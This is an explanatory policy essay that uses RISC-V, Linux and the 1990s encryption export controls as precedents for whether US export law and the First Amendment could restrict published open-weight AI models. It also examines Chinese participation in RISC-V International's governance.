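# Open Hardware Standards as a Precedent for Controlling Open AI

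## Open standards, open code and export controls

An export control requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign countries or customers. An open technology is one that its owners have published for anyone to use, usually for free and without asking who the user is. Export controls work poorly on open technologies because a licence requirement depends on restricting access, while publication gives everyone access. Companies and governments under American restrictions have therefore built on open technologies, including RISC-V (a standard for processors), Linux (an operating system) and Android (Google's phone software, which is based on Linux).

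How much did the controls achieve in those cases, and would similar controls achieve more or less against AI models that anyone can download? *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued that open AI models, like RISC-V, will keep spreading, and that the United States can either restrict their development or champion them. The parallel may hold, but a processor standard and a trained model are open in importantly different senses.

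### What "open" can mean

RISC-V is an instruction set architecture (ISA), the specification of the commands that software uses and chips must carry out. Most laptops and desktops use x86, which belongs to Intel and AMD. Nearly all phones use an ISA from the British company Arm, which charges chip designers to use it. RISC-V originated at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, and anyone may implement it without paying a fee. The Swiss non-profit RISC-V International, which maintains the specification, compares it to a dictionary, which "can't run programs". Only the organisation's members may put the RISC-V name on their products, and those products must comply with the standard.

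Linux is open source code, the human-readable text of a program. A user can compile it (translate it into a processor's commands) and run it within hours. Its developers maintain a main version, called the upstream, from which others take updates. Anyone who dislikes the upstream's direction can keep a separate copy, called a fork.

The core design, a worked-out processor circuit, comes between the specification and the chip. Although the RISC-V ISA is open, a company that builds a RISC-V processor can keep its core design completely closed, and many do. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* places the commercially sensitive knowledge in these implementations, which firms such as SiFive and Tenstorrent license to customers much as Arm does.

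An open-weight AI model is a finished product, closer to a compiled program than to a blueprint. The developer releases the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and the file works without further development on a sufficiently powerful computer.

In practice, these cases differ in how much work publication leaves to the recipient. Someone with an ISA manual still has to do nearly all of it. Someone with an open core design needs a factory, and someone with Linux or a set of model weights needs a computer to run it on. Economists call these additional requirements complements, and a government that cannot recall a published file may still be able to control its complements.

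### From specification to working computer

The TH1520, a modest Chinese processor, shows how many complements a chip has. Its designer, T-Head, is a subsidiary of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. T-Head paid nothing for the ISA and designed its own core, the C910. In October 2021 Alibaba announced that it was releasing the C910 design and three others, as Aufranc reported in *Alibaba open sources four RISC-V cores*. According to SemiWiki's *Alibaba open sources four RISC-V cores*, the files went up on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The release may be incomplete. A software engineer who read the code for Chips and Cheese's technical review, *Alibaba/T-HEAD's Xuantie C910*, thought that a program had probably generated parts of it from another source that T-Head has not disclosed.

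The next step is design software. Electronic design automation (EDA) tools turn a description of what a circuit should do into a layout that a factory can manufacture. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates that three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of this market. Their products are proprietary. The factory is even less open. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the TH1520 on its 12-nanometre process (the figure is a rough label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller means newer). Having the C910 source code does not entitle anyone to manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

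The result is an ordinary physical product that customers can buy but not download. It has four C910 cores running at 1.85 gigahertz and is sold on a small circuit board called the LicheePi.

The chip then needs software. This step is open again, but open-source software doesn't automatically support every feature of a RISC-V chip. Sophgo, another Chinese designer, put T-Head cores into 64-core server processors, and *Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (Brown, 2025) tested two generations of them. The earlier SG2042 followed a preliminary version of RISC-V's vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. Mainline compilers supported only the ratified version, so programmers who wanted to use the SG2042's vector instructions needed a forked compiler that might lag behind the mainline one. The later SG2044 follows the ratified standard, and Linux developers added support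 for it to the mainline kernel in mid-2025.

The two ends of the chain are open, the core design may be, and the middle is closed. Sauter, Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Basilisk*, came about as near as anyone has to opening the middle. Their chip, which can run Linux, combines an open RISC-V core with open design tools and an openly published description of a 130-nanometre process from IHP, a German research institute. At its normal voltage it reaches 62 megahertz, roughly a thirtieth of the TH1520's clock speed. The old process probably explains far more of that gap than the open tools do. On a measure that adjusts for the manufacturing process, the number of logic gates a signal must pass through in one clock cycle, Basilisk scored 51, against 46 for a related chip that engineers had implemented commercially. The middle is still not fully open, because IHP published the information a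 designer needs to use its factory but kept control of the factory itself.

### What a control attaches to

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on civilian and dual-use exports. A person may trade without a licence unless a provision requires one. Under *Part 736*, which sets out the prohibitions, whether a licence is required depends on five facts: the item, its destination, its end user, its end use, and the exporter's own conduct, such as financing or arranging freight for a weapons project.

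Whether an export needs a licence usually depends on both the item and its destination. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items and a chart of the countries for which each needs a licence. An advanced AI chip needs a licence for China, for example, but an ordinary keyboard is not on the list and can go almost anywhere. BIS changes the requirements as buyers find ways round them. In November 2026 it added licence requirements for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

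The same rule contains an end-use control, which requires a licence for advanced computing items that a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The control applies even if the data centre is in a third country and the chips never leave it. The agency's announcement (BIS, 2026) said the aim was to stop firms from obtaining remotely what they could not lawfully import.

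End-user controls restrict exports to named customers, mainly through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. BIS added Sophgo in January 2025, in a rule that named 16 companies. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) cited the firms' work on advanced computing chips that further China's weapons development, their sales to Chinese public security bodies, and the risk that they would divert goods to Huawei, a telecoms and chip company already on the list. The rule requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and officials must review applications with a presumption of denial.

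The list has two limits. First, it does not currently cover firms just because listed companies own them. BIS extended the restrictions in September 2025 to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but suspended that change within weeks. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. Second, the restrictions apply only to items "subject to the EAR". Technology and software published without limits on further sharing mostly fall outside the regulations, so Sophgo's listing does not stop it from downloading the RISC-V manual or the Linux kernel.

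Unlike these controls, restrictions on the activities of "US persons" can apply even when the item is outside the EAR. US persons need a licence to support certain foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, or certain military-intelligence users. In October 2022, BIS extended this approach by restricting US persons from servicing chipmaking equipment in China, according to an analysis of RISC-V by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. CSET regards a restriction of this kind as the only clear legal means of controlling the RISC-V standard itself.

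### Exports that never cross the American border

BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the export regulations, treats showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A chip company in California may therefore need a licence before one of its foreign engineers opens a file. The definition covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

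Goods made abroad can be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in two ways. First, a foreign product is generally subject to the EAR if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25% of its value. The threshold is 10% for a short list of heavily restricted destinations, and for some sensitive items there is no minimum. Second, under the foreign direct product rules, an item made wholly outside the United States can be subject to the EAR regardless of how much American content it has. This can happen because its maker used specified American technology or software, or because an essential machine in the factory, which can include testing equipment, is itself the product of such technology.

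Sophgo's entry on the list carries a "footnote 4" designation, which applies a broad version of this rule. A Taiwanese or Korean factory that runs on the specified American-derived equipment needs an American licence to make covered chips for Sophgo, even though no American company is party to the sale. The rule's reach depends entirely on the closed middle of the chain. It would not apply if the factory used no such equipment and the designer used no such software.

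The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions separately from Commerce's export controls. It enforces embargoes and blocks dealings with particular countries, companies and people, mostly under emergency economic powers. Commerce looks chiefly at what an item is and where it will end up, while OFAC restricts dealings such as payments, contracts and services, and sometimes any business at all. The two systems overlap, and satisfying one agency does not satisfy the other. Some OFAC rules bar exports by American-owned foreign firms even when the American content falls below the Commerce threshold. An American company may therefore be barred from selling support for a program to a sanctioned customer even if the program is free to download.

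### When has a control worked?

Four measures apply to each case. Denial means the target went without the controlled item. Delay is the time the target lost before getting the item or a tolerable substitute. Added cost covers the higher prices, wasted engineering and worse products it accepted in the meantime. Side effects are the control's effects on the country that imposed it. These can be large. CSET describes how, after the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, American firms had to leave important telecoms standards bodies because Huawei took part in them, and BIS then had to write an exemption and later widen it.

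All four need a comparison with what would have happened without the control, which nobody can observe. For example, Sophgo's SG2044 gained upstream Linux support, and Brown published benchmarks of it, within eight months of the company's listing. The listing clearly did not prevent the processor from existing. But one working test machine does not show how many Sophgo could make afterwards, in whose factory, or at what price, and the silicon may well predate the listing.

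An export control can leak steadily and still delay its target by years, so a leak does not prove that the control failed. South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) reports that Washington listed Sophgo after a chip TSMC had made to its order turned up inside a Huawei AI processor. This was a leak, because the chip reached a company the controls were supposed to keep it from. Whether the control failed depends on how many such chips Huawei obtained, what it paid, and how many it would have bought had TSMC been free to take its orders. A control can also fail without leaking if the target uses published materials to build an adequate substitute at home.

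## Why published technology falls outside US export law

Until 2000, the United States controlled the export of some published encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. The State Department classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence to send such a program abroad even if any American could read its source code for free. Programmers, professors and companies spent most of the 1990s fighting or working around that rule. The encryption exception in today's regulations is what remains of it.

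### Encryption as a munition

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people put copies on internet servers, and people abroad were soon using it. In 1993 the Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

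The controls applied to code on a disk or a website but not to code on paper. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could freely export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed in the back, but needed a licence for a floppy disk holding the same code. PGP's supporters took advantage of this. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version, corrected the errors and compiled a working program. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on the scope of the EAR, a printed book of encryption source code is still not subject to the regulations, while the same code in electronic form can be.

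President Clinton transferred civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's by an executive order of 15 November 1996. The transfer did not immediately free PGP from export controls, because the government excluded encryption from Commerce's existing general exemption for publicly available technology and software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) exempted publicly available software "except software controlled for EI [encryption items] reasons". A supplement in the same Code, which answered exporters' questions about publishing, said its answers did not apply to the transferred encryption software.

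Under a provision that the Bureau of Industry and Security still keeps, putting encryption software on a website that people abroad can open counts as exporting it, unless the person who uploads it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer.

The government justified these controls by the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", not by any ideas the code may convey, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*. That wording dates from 1996 and had a legal purpose. A federal judge had held that April that source code was speech, which the First Amendment protects.

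### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle while he was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, and he wanted to publish it as both a paper and source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel heard the case in San Francisco. After her first ruling, she went further and held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, first in the State Department's version and then, in 1997, in the Commerce Department's. A prior restraint requires a speaker to get official permission before speaking, and American courts presume such rules invalid.

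A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion over applications and no firm deadline for deciding them, and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

The 1999 decision, famous for establishing that code is speech, is not a precedent. The full Ninth Circuit voted that September to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. She dismissed it in 2003 after government lawyers said they would not enforce the remaining rules against the kind of work Bernstein described. Her earlier rulings stand, but a district judge's decision does not bind any other court.

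*Junger v. Daley* binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, the states the Sixth Circuit covers. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But because code also makes a computer do things, the court said that restrictions on it should face intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a restriction must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government must also show that the harm is real and that the restriction will relieve it directly and materially. The court sent the case back to be reconsidered under new export rules, so it never decided whether the encryption controls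 passed the test.

A year later the Second Circuit, in New York, applied much the same test to a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. Treating code as speech therefore lets its publisher challenge a restriction in court, but may offer little protection beyond that.

### What the encryption controls achieved

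Commerce gave up most of the controls in January 2000. Anyone could then export publicly available encryption source code without prior review, provided they sent the government a copy or the internet address. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review. A second rule, in the Federal Register (2000) that October, gave object code compiled from public source code the same treatment as the source code. The notice requirement lasted another two decades, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended it for public source code, except where the code uses "non-standard cryptography". According to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, this generally means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted.

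The first of the four measures is denial, and the controls failed to deny encryption to anyone who made an effort to get it. Free copies of PGP were available abroad throughout, and foreign programmers wrote their own software. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

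The export controls did delay strong encryption for ordinary foreign users, by about five years. Most people never went looking for encryption and used whatever came with their browser. Netscape and Microsoft could not freely export their full-strength browsers, so they shipped "export-grade" versions abroad, with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possibilities, few enough to try them all, and in August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, did so in about eight days on his institute's spare computers. A 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. The controls caused the delay by restraining a few large American companies that sold products and had a lot to lose, and they had no comparable effect on published code.

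The added cost fell heavily on the same companies, which had to maintain two versions of their products and lost sales to foreign rivals. In 1996, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated that the losses were at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

The worst side effect of the controls surfaced fifteen years after they ended. Engineers had built weak encryption modes into the protocol that secures web connections so that servers could connect to export-grade browsers, and many servers still supported those modes after they had been largely forgotten. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker positioned between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message so that it seemed to request export-grade encryption. The server answered with a 512-bit key, the old export limit. The browser should have refused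 the weak key because it had not requested one, but bugs in Apple's, Microsoft's and Google's software let it through. The attacker could then break the key in several hours, for around $100 of rented computing, and read the traffic. Over a third of secure websites with valid certificates accepted the weak mode, including the public site of the National Security Agency (NSA), the eavesdropping agency on whose behalf the government had largely imposed the controls.

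Two months later David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues published Logjam, an attack that exploited a flaw in the protocol itself and did not need a browser bug. The flaw was in a procedure called Diffie–Hellman, which two computers use to agree on a secret key through arithmetic with a large prime number. In export mode the prime was only 512 bits long. Most of the work of breaking the procedure depends on the prime, not the particular connection, so an attacker can do it once, in advance. After a week of computing on one prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, that week of computing exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites.

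Weak encryption exposed Americans along with everyone else. That harm has to be weighed against whatever the NSA learned from five years of weakly encrypted foreign traffic, which only the government knows.

### The published exclusion today

The exemption for public material survived the 1990s for everything except encryption. It is now the published exclusion in section 734.7 of the regulations, and eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* gives the text as it stood in August 2026. Applying the exclusion takes three steps.

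Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), only unclassified technology and software can be "published" in the legal sense. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use or maintain an item, and software as programs. Information that is neither is outside the EAR anyway.

To count as published, technology must be available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. Under the rule, a publisher can meet this condition by selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one, placing the material in an open library, handing it out at a conference that the interested public can attend, or posting it on a public website. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers also counts, if the sender intends it to become public on acceptance. Neither the price nor the reader's nationality matters.

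A release does not count as published if it limits who can get the technology or whether they can pass it on. A company that gives its source code to customers under a confidentiality agreement has not published it, however many customers it has. Many developers release AI models under licences that allow copying but forbid certain uses, such as building weapons. These cases are less clear, but the rule mentions only restrictions on "further dissemination", so a limit on use probably does not disqualify a release. A licence that excluded whole countries would be harder to reconcile with the rule.

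The timing of publication also matters. The 2001 text covered material that was "already published or will be published", while the current text covers material that "has been made available", along with the submissions to reviewers and organisers just described. Under the current text's plain wording, if a company emails a file to a foreign customer on Thursday, the file is still subject to the EAR even if the company intends to post it on Friday.

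Encryption software is an exception, because it stays subject to the EAR even when published unless it meets the conditions in § 742.15. Publicly available source code that uses standard cryptography is now exempt without notice to BIS, so a developer can post an ordinary open-source encryption library without any paperwork. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher must tell BIS where it is or send a copy. The exemption for source code comes from § 742.15, since § 734.7 expressly releases only object code.

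The rule has one other exception, which Commerce added in 2020. Software or technology for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in a form ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. This exception may matter more to AI than the one for encryption. It shows that BIS can bring a category of published files back under control because of what a machine will make from them, and can do so by amending a regulation, without a new law from Congress. An exception for the weights of certain AI models could follow the same pattern. It might not work, since gun files had been circulating for years before 2020 and are still easy to find.

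Congress mildly restrained new export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. Before officials control an "emerging" technology under the act, they must consider how far other countries have developed it, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean (2025) analyses the act in *AI Export Controls* and concludes that many controls on AI software would do badly by these criteria. She also points out that the existing controls are narrow and aimed only at closed models. The criteria may restrain an agency that takes them seriously, but courts usually defer to the government on exports, so a company could not count on a judge to enforce them.

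### What stays under control

The exclusion covers only published technology and software, never hardware, so a chip can need a licence even if its full design is on GitHub. However, a foreign chip does not come under American jurisdiction merely because its designer followed a published American document. The foreign direct product rules depend on technology or software that is subject to the EAR, and published material is not.

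Unpublished know-how also stays under export control, and much engineering knowledge is unpublished. The manual for an open processor core does not explain how to make it run 20% faster on a particular factory's process. An American engineer who has worked that out and explains it to a foreign customer is exporting technology, even though the core itself is public. A company's private changes to an open program also stay under control.

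The exclusion does not lift the restrictions on US persons either. An American may be free to publish a program but still need a licence to install it for a foreign military-intelligence agency.

### Three items, three results

The RISC-V specification clearly qualifies as published because RISC-V International posts it for anyone to read, copy and redistribute. It includes processor instructions that speed up encryption, but the encryption exception to the exclusion for published technology covers only software, and the specification is a document. The EAR also separately exempt "non-proprietary system descriptions" and information released for certain standards work.

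Suppose that a company in California has designed its own RISC-V core, kept the design secret, and wants to license it to Sophgo, the Chinese chip designer on the Entity List. The files are technology or software, and the company shares them only under contract, so they fail at the second step and are subject to the EAR. Because Sophgo is listed, the company needs a licence even if the core is too modest to appear on the Commerce Control List, and officials will probably refuse it. Implementing an open standard does not exempt the core. If the company instead posted the complete design online for anyone to copy, Sophgo could lawfully take it, but the company would lose its licence fees. Companies usually keep valuable designs unpublished so they can sell them, and those designs therefore remain subject to the EAR.

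Once a developer has posted model weights, they fall outside the export rules, as the specification does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a June 2026 order restricting foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, argues that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, since the weights and the model's architecture together are the whole working model. Weights could also be called software, but for an open release this makes no difference, because the exclusion covers both and the weights are neither encryption software nor a gun file. The classification could matter a good deal for unpublished weights, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code. A developer may need a licence before a foreign employee in the United States can handle weights if they are technology, but not if they are more like object code.

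Before release, the weights are in the same legal position as the secret core. A developer needs a licence to send them privately to a listed company, but not to post them for everyone, including that company. This looks perverse if the aim is to keep the model from that company. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

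### Informational materials in sanctions law

BIS can change the published exclusion because it is a regulation, but sanctions law has a protection that only Congress can change. The president imposes most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). A 1988 amendment named after Representative Howard Berman forbids using that act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", trade in information or informational materials. Congress broadened the Berman Amendment in 1994 to cover any format or medium, and its list of examples includes publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs.

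Federal judges have enforced the amendment. In 2020, the Trump administration tried to use IEEPA to cut off TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because users exchange informational materials on the app. The government argued that it was regulating only business transactions, but both judges said the effect was to restrict the materials indirectly. These were preliminary rulings, and no appeals court reviewed them before the Biden administration withdrew the orders.

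Treasury reads the amendment more narrowly. Its sanctions rules generally protect only materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, so an American can sell a finished book to an Iranian reader but may need permission to write one to order. Treasury's Iran rules also deny the protection to exports of software subject to the EAR, but this does not affect published software, which is not subject to the EAR.

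A file of model weights may count as informational material because it exists before anyone downloads it and the statute applies regardless of format. But everything on the statutory list is something that a person reads, watches or listens to, and nobody reads weights. The Harvard Law Review essay considers it arguable that a model and its outputs are informational materials, and notes that a plaintiff challenging the June order has made the argument. Even a clear win would have limited value to developers, because the amendment restricts IEEPA, while the EAR now rest on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. The government could still try to block weights through export controls if it could not do so through sanctions.

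### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment binds both agencies, so it may be the only firm legal obstacle to controlling published weights. No appeals court has ruled on whether it protects the weights.

The encryption cases offer less support for publishing model weights than for publishing source code. Junger won protection for source code because programmers read it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that humans use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Researchers do learn a lot from weights by running, probing and altering a model, but that seems closer to studying a specimen than to reading a text.

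Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* reaches a similar view by looking at the purpose of the law. A rule against transmitting dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and courts have repeatedly upheld such rules even for source code, which expresses far more than weights do. The government wrote the same reasoning into the encryption rules in 1996. A law could still go too far, according to the essay, if it put onerous restrictions on a tool people use to express themselves.

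On the opposing side, another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a claim to be "pure speech", though it acknowledges that the point is contestable. If it is right, a restriction would face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government would have to prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest and limits no more speech than necessary. Some commenters made a more modest argument by analogy, according to NTIA, the Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications and information policy. They wanted open-weight models to receive the same protection that some courts have given to open-source software.

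Part of the debate is about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs, which bears indirectly on weights. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues for protecting outputs because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails. The second argument could extend to weights, since those choices are fixed in them. Alexander Tsesis, a law professor at Florida State University, stresses that language models lack the intention and consciousness of a human speaker, and thinks this bears on whether the First Amendment covers what they generate (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech*, 2026). But a court could protect outputs and still allow a control on weights, particularly if people could still use the model through its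 developer's website.

If a court gives weights any protection, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the test from *Junger*. The government would then have to show that its rule would reduce the harm. That might be difficult because, as NTIA points out, the risks will persist unless other countries able to build such models restrict them too. An ineffective control might therefore also be unlawful. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the government little room to regulate open-weight models.

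Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposed in October that lawmakers stop waiting to learn whether weights are speech, which he considers unclear. He recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights, which could allow the system to survive a ruling either way.

The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for censoring films. Under *Freedman*, a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof there. In export licensing, by contrast, the applicant has to make the case for a licence, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts the agency's decisions from ordinary judicial review. The Ninth Circuit panel found similar faults in the encryption rules in 1999.

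Film censorship is an imperfect guide, though. If a censor wrongly let a film through, the state could still prosecute the cinema and stop the next showing, but a regulator who ran out of time and let a dangerous model through could not get the weights back. Officials would therefore want long reviews, which the *Freedman* rules are meant to prevent.

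## Attempts to restrict American work on RISC-V

American law does not control the published RISC-V specification, so members of Congress have asked for controls on the Americans who help write it. They first asked in October 2023 and made their latest prominent request in September 2025. By early December 2026, BIS had apparently issued no rule on RISC-V.

### From Berkeley to Switzerland

RISC-V began in Berkeley's Parallel Computing Laboratory, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later helped fund it. In 2015 its supporters set up the RISC-V Foundation, a non-profit based in Delaware, to maintain the specification. In late 2019 the foundation decided to move to Switzerland, where it became RISC-V International, with articles of association dated 6 March 2020. According to CSIS, the organization grew from 236 members in 2019 to over 4,600 in 2025.

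The foundation said it moved because its mission was to let universities, governments and companies outside the United States use and develop the technology. CSIS writes more bluntly that the foundation moved to avoid possible breaches of American sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese members. The timing fits CSIS's account, since BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019.

Unlike a Swiss association, a Delaware non-profit is a US person, so the government could have ordered it to get a licence before working with particular members. CSET concludes that BIS can no longer restrict publication of the standard or Chinese companies' participation. The move to Switzerland probably mattered more for participation than for publication, because the exclusion for published information would have protected the specification in Delaware too.

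The American members, including Qualcomm, Google and Nvidia, are still US persons, and the unpublished technology they send abroad from the United States is still subject to the EAR, whether it goes to Switzerland or China. Any American control on RISC-V therefore has to work through them.

### Who decides what goes into the standard

RISC-V has a small base instruction set, and members add features through optional extensions. RISC-V International's *Policy Questions & Answers* requires a group that wants to write an extension to have the support of at least three corporate-level members. The group drafts the extension and freezes the text. The organization's *Specification Status* lists the remaining steps: a public review, approval by the committee chairs, and votes by the Technical Steering Committee (TSC) and then the board. Nobody can revise an extension after the board ratifies it,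 so any change requires another extension.

Members buy most of the seats on both bodies. Under RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2026), any company or other legal entity that pays at least $250,000 a year appoints a director and a TSC member. For $100,000 it gets only the TSC seat. The $100,000 members and companies that pay between $5,000 and $35,000 together elect three directors. Individuals, universities and non-profits pay nothing and elect two directors.

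Chinese organisations have bought many seats. In 2025, CSIS counted 12 of them among the 24 premier members, who hold the two most expensive grades of membership. Chinese organisations also held 12 of the 29 votes on the TSC in May 2026, according to the minutes in RISC-V International's *2026-05-06 TSC Meeting* (2026). If everyone voted, those 12 would need three allies to pass a specification, which takes a majority, but they could block the charter of a new working group, which takes two-thirds. There is little sign that they vote as a bloc, though. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* shows no more than two objections in any TSC vote completed between January and early August 2026.

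A seat is also less useful to a member who does not attend meetings. Only five of the 12 Chinese members attended the May meeting, compared with 12 of the other 17. The meeting started at 11 a.m. on the American east coast, which is 11 p.m. in Beijing. According to the same minutes, three members were about to lose their votes for inactivity: the American design-software company Synopsys, a chip subsidiary of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

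In a September 2025 letter to the head of BIS, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote that Chinese firms made up "nearly half" of RISC-V International's board (Warner 2025). In November 2026, six of the 22 directors listed on the organisation's website came from Chinese organisations, including a laboratory in Shenzhen, and nine from American companies. The board may have changed in between. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, now have TSC seats but no director. But CSIS, also writing in 2025, described the board as split between the United States, China and Europe, with the Americans slightly ahead. Warner's figure fits the premier membership better than the board. He was right that two companies on the Entity List, Huawei and the processor designer Phytium, had directors, and both still do.

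### The first Chinese-led extension

In August 2026 RISC-V International ratified SPMP, an extension for supervisor-level physical memory protection. Du and Yang, who edited the specification, *RISC-V S-level Physical Memory Protection (SPMP)* (2026), work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Large processors keep programs out of each other's memory with page tables, layered indexes that the processor consults to find a program's data and check its permissions. Small chips in cars, sensors and industrial controllers often omit page tables to save space and power. On such chips, RISC-V previously let only the lowest-level firmware restrict access to memory, so the operating system needed the firmware's help to protect itself from a faulty application. SPMP gives the operating system up to 64 entries of its own. Each entry specifies a region of memory and who may read, write or execute there,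 and the processor checks every access against them.

The Shanghai team submitted its first draft in September 2019, almost seven years before ratification. In July 2026 the TSC sent the extension to the board by 20 votes to none, with three abstentions. *零的突破！中国标准用7年改写英特尔等主导历史* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, reports that this was the first instruction-set feature that a mainland Chinese team had started and led since the foundation began in 2015. It adds that foreign teams, at companies such as SiFive, Meta and Qualcomm, led all the other extensions approved in 2026. The article is celebratory, but there is no obvious reason it would omit earlier Chinese successes. RISC-V International's *Ratified ISA Extensions* has 49 entries between December 2019 and October 2025, so the Chinese share of the leadership is far below its share of the seats.

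Chinese firms can influence the standard without leading an extension. They comment and vote on other teams' drafts, and the encryption extensions ratified in November 2021 include instructions for SM3 and SM4, two Chinese national standards for hashing and encrypting data. But if Chinese firms dominated the standard, as the lawmakers feared, a Chinese team would probably have led an extension before 2026.

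### What happened when Washington excluded Huawei

American companies had already faced the problem of sharing a standards body with a listed firm. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, some left telecoms standards bodies or stopped contributing because they feared that discussing unpublished technical ideas in front of Huawei's staff, as engineers do at standards meetings, would count as an unlicensed export. Huawei could still attend, make proposals and vote.

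In June 2020, BIS issued an exemption that let companies share less sensitive technology with Huawei and its listed affiliates without a licence, if the purpose was to develop a standard. The technology had to be either absent from the Commerce Control List or on it solely for anti-terrorism reasons. Companies still had the same problem with every other firm on the Entity List, so in September 2022 BIS extended the exemption to the whole list and to software. It issued a third rule in July 2024 to address some of the industry's remaining complaints about uncertainty, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says*.

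In these meetings, the listing had done Huawei little harm but had silenced its American competitors. Nobody seems to have measured how much influence the Americans lost, and the companies that complained would have preferred looser rules anyway. Still, BIS accepted their argument three times, under two presidents, while tightening almost every other control on Huawei.

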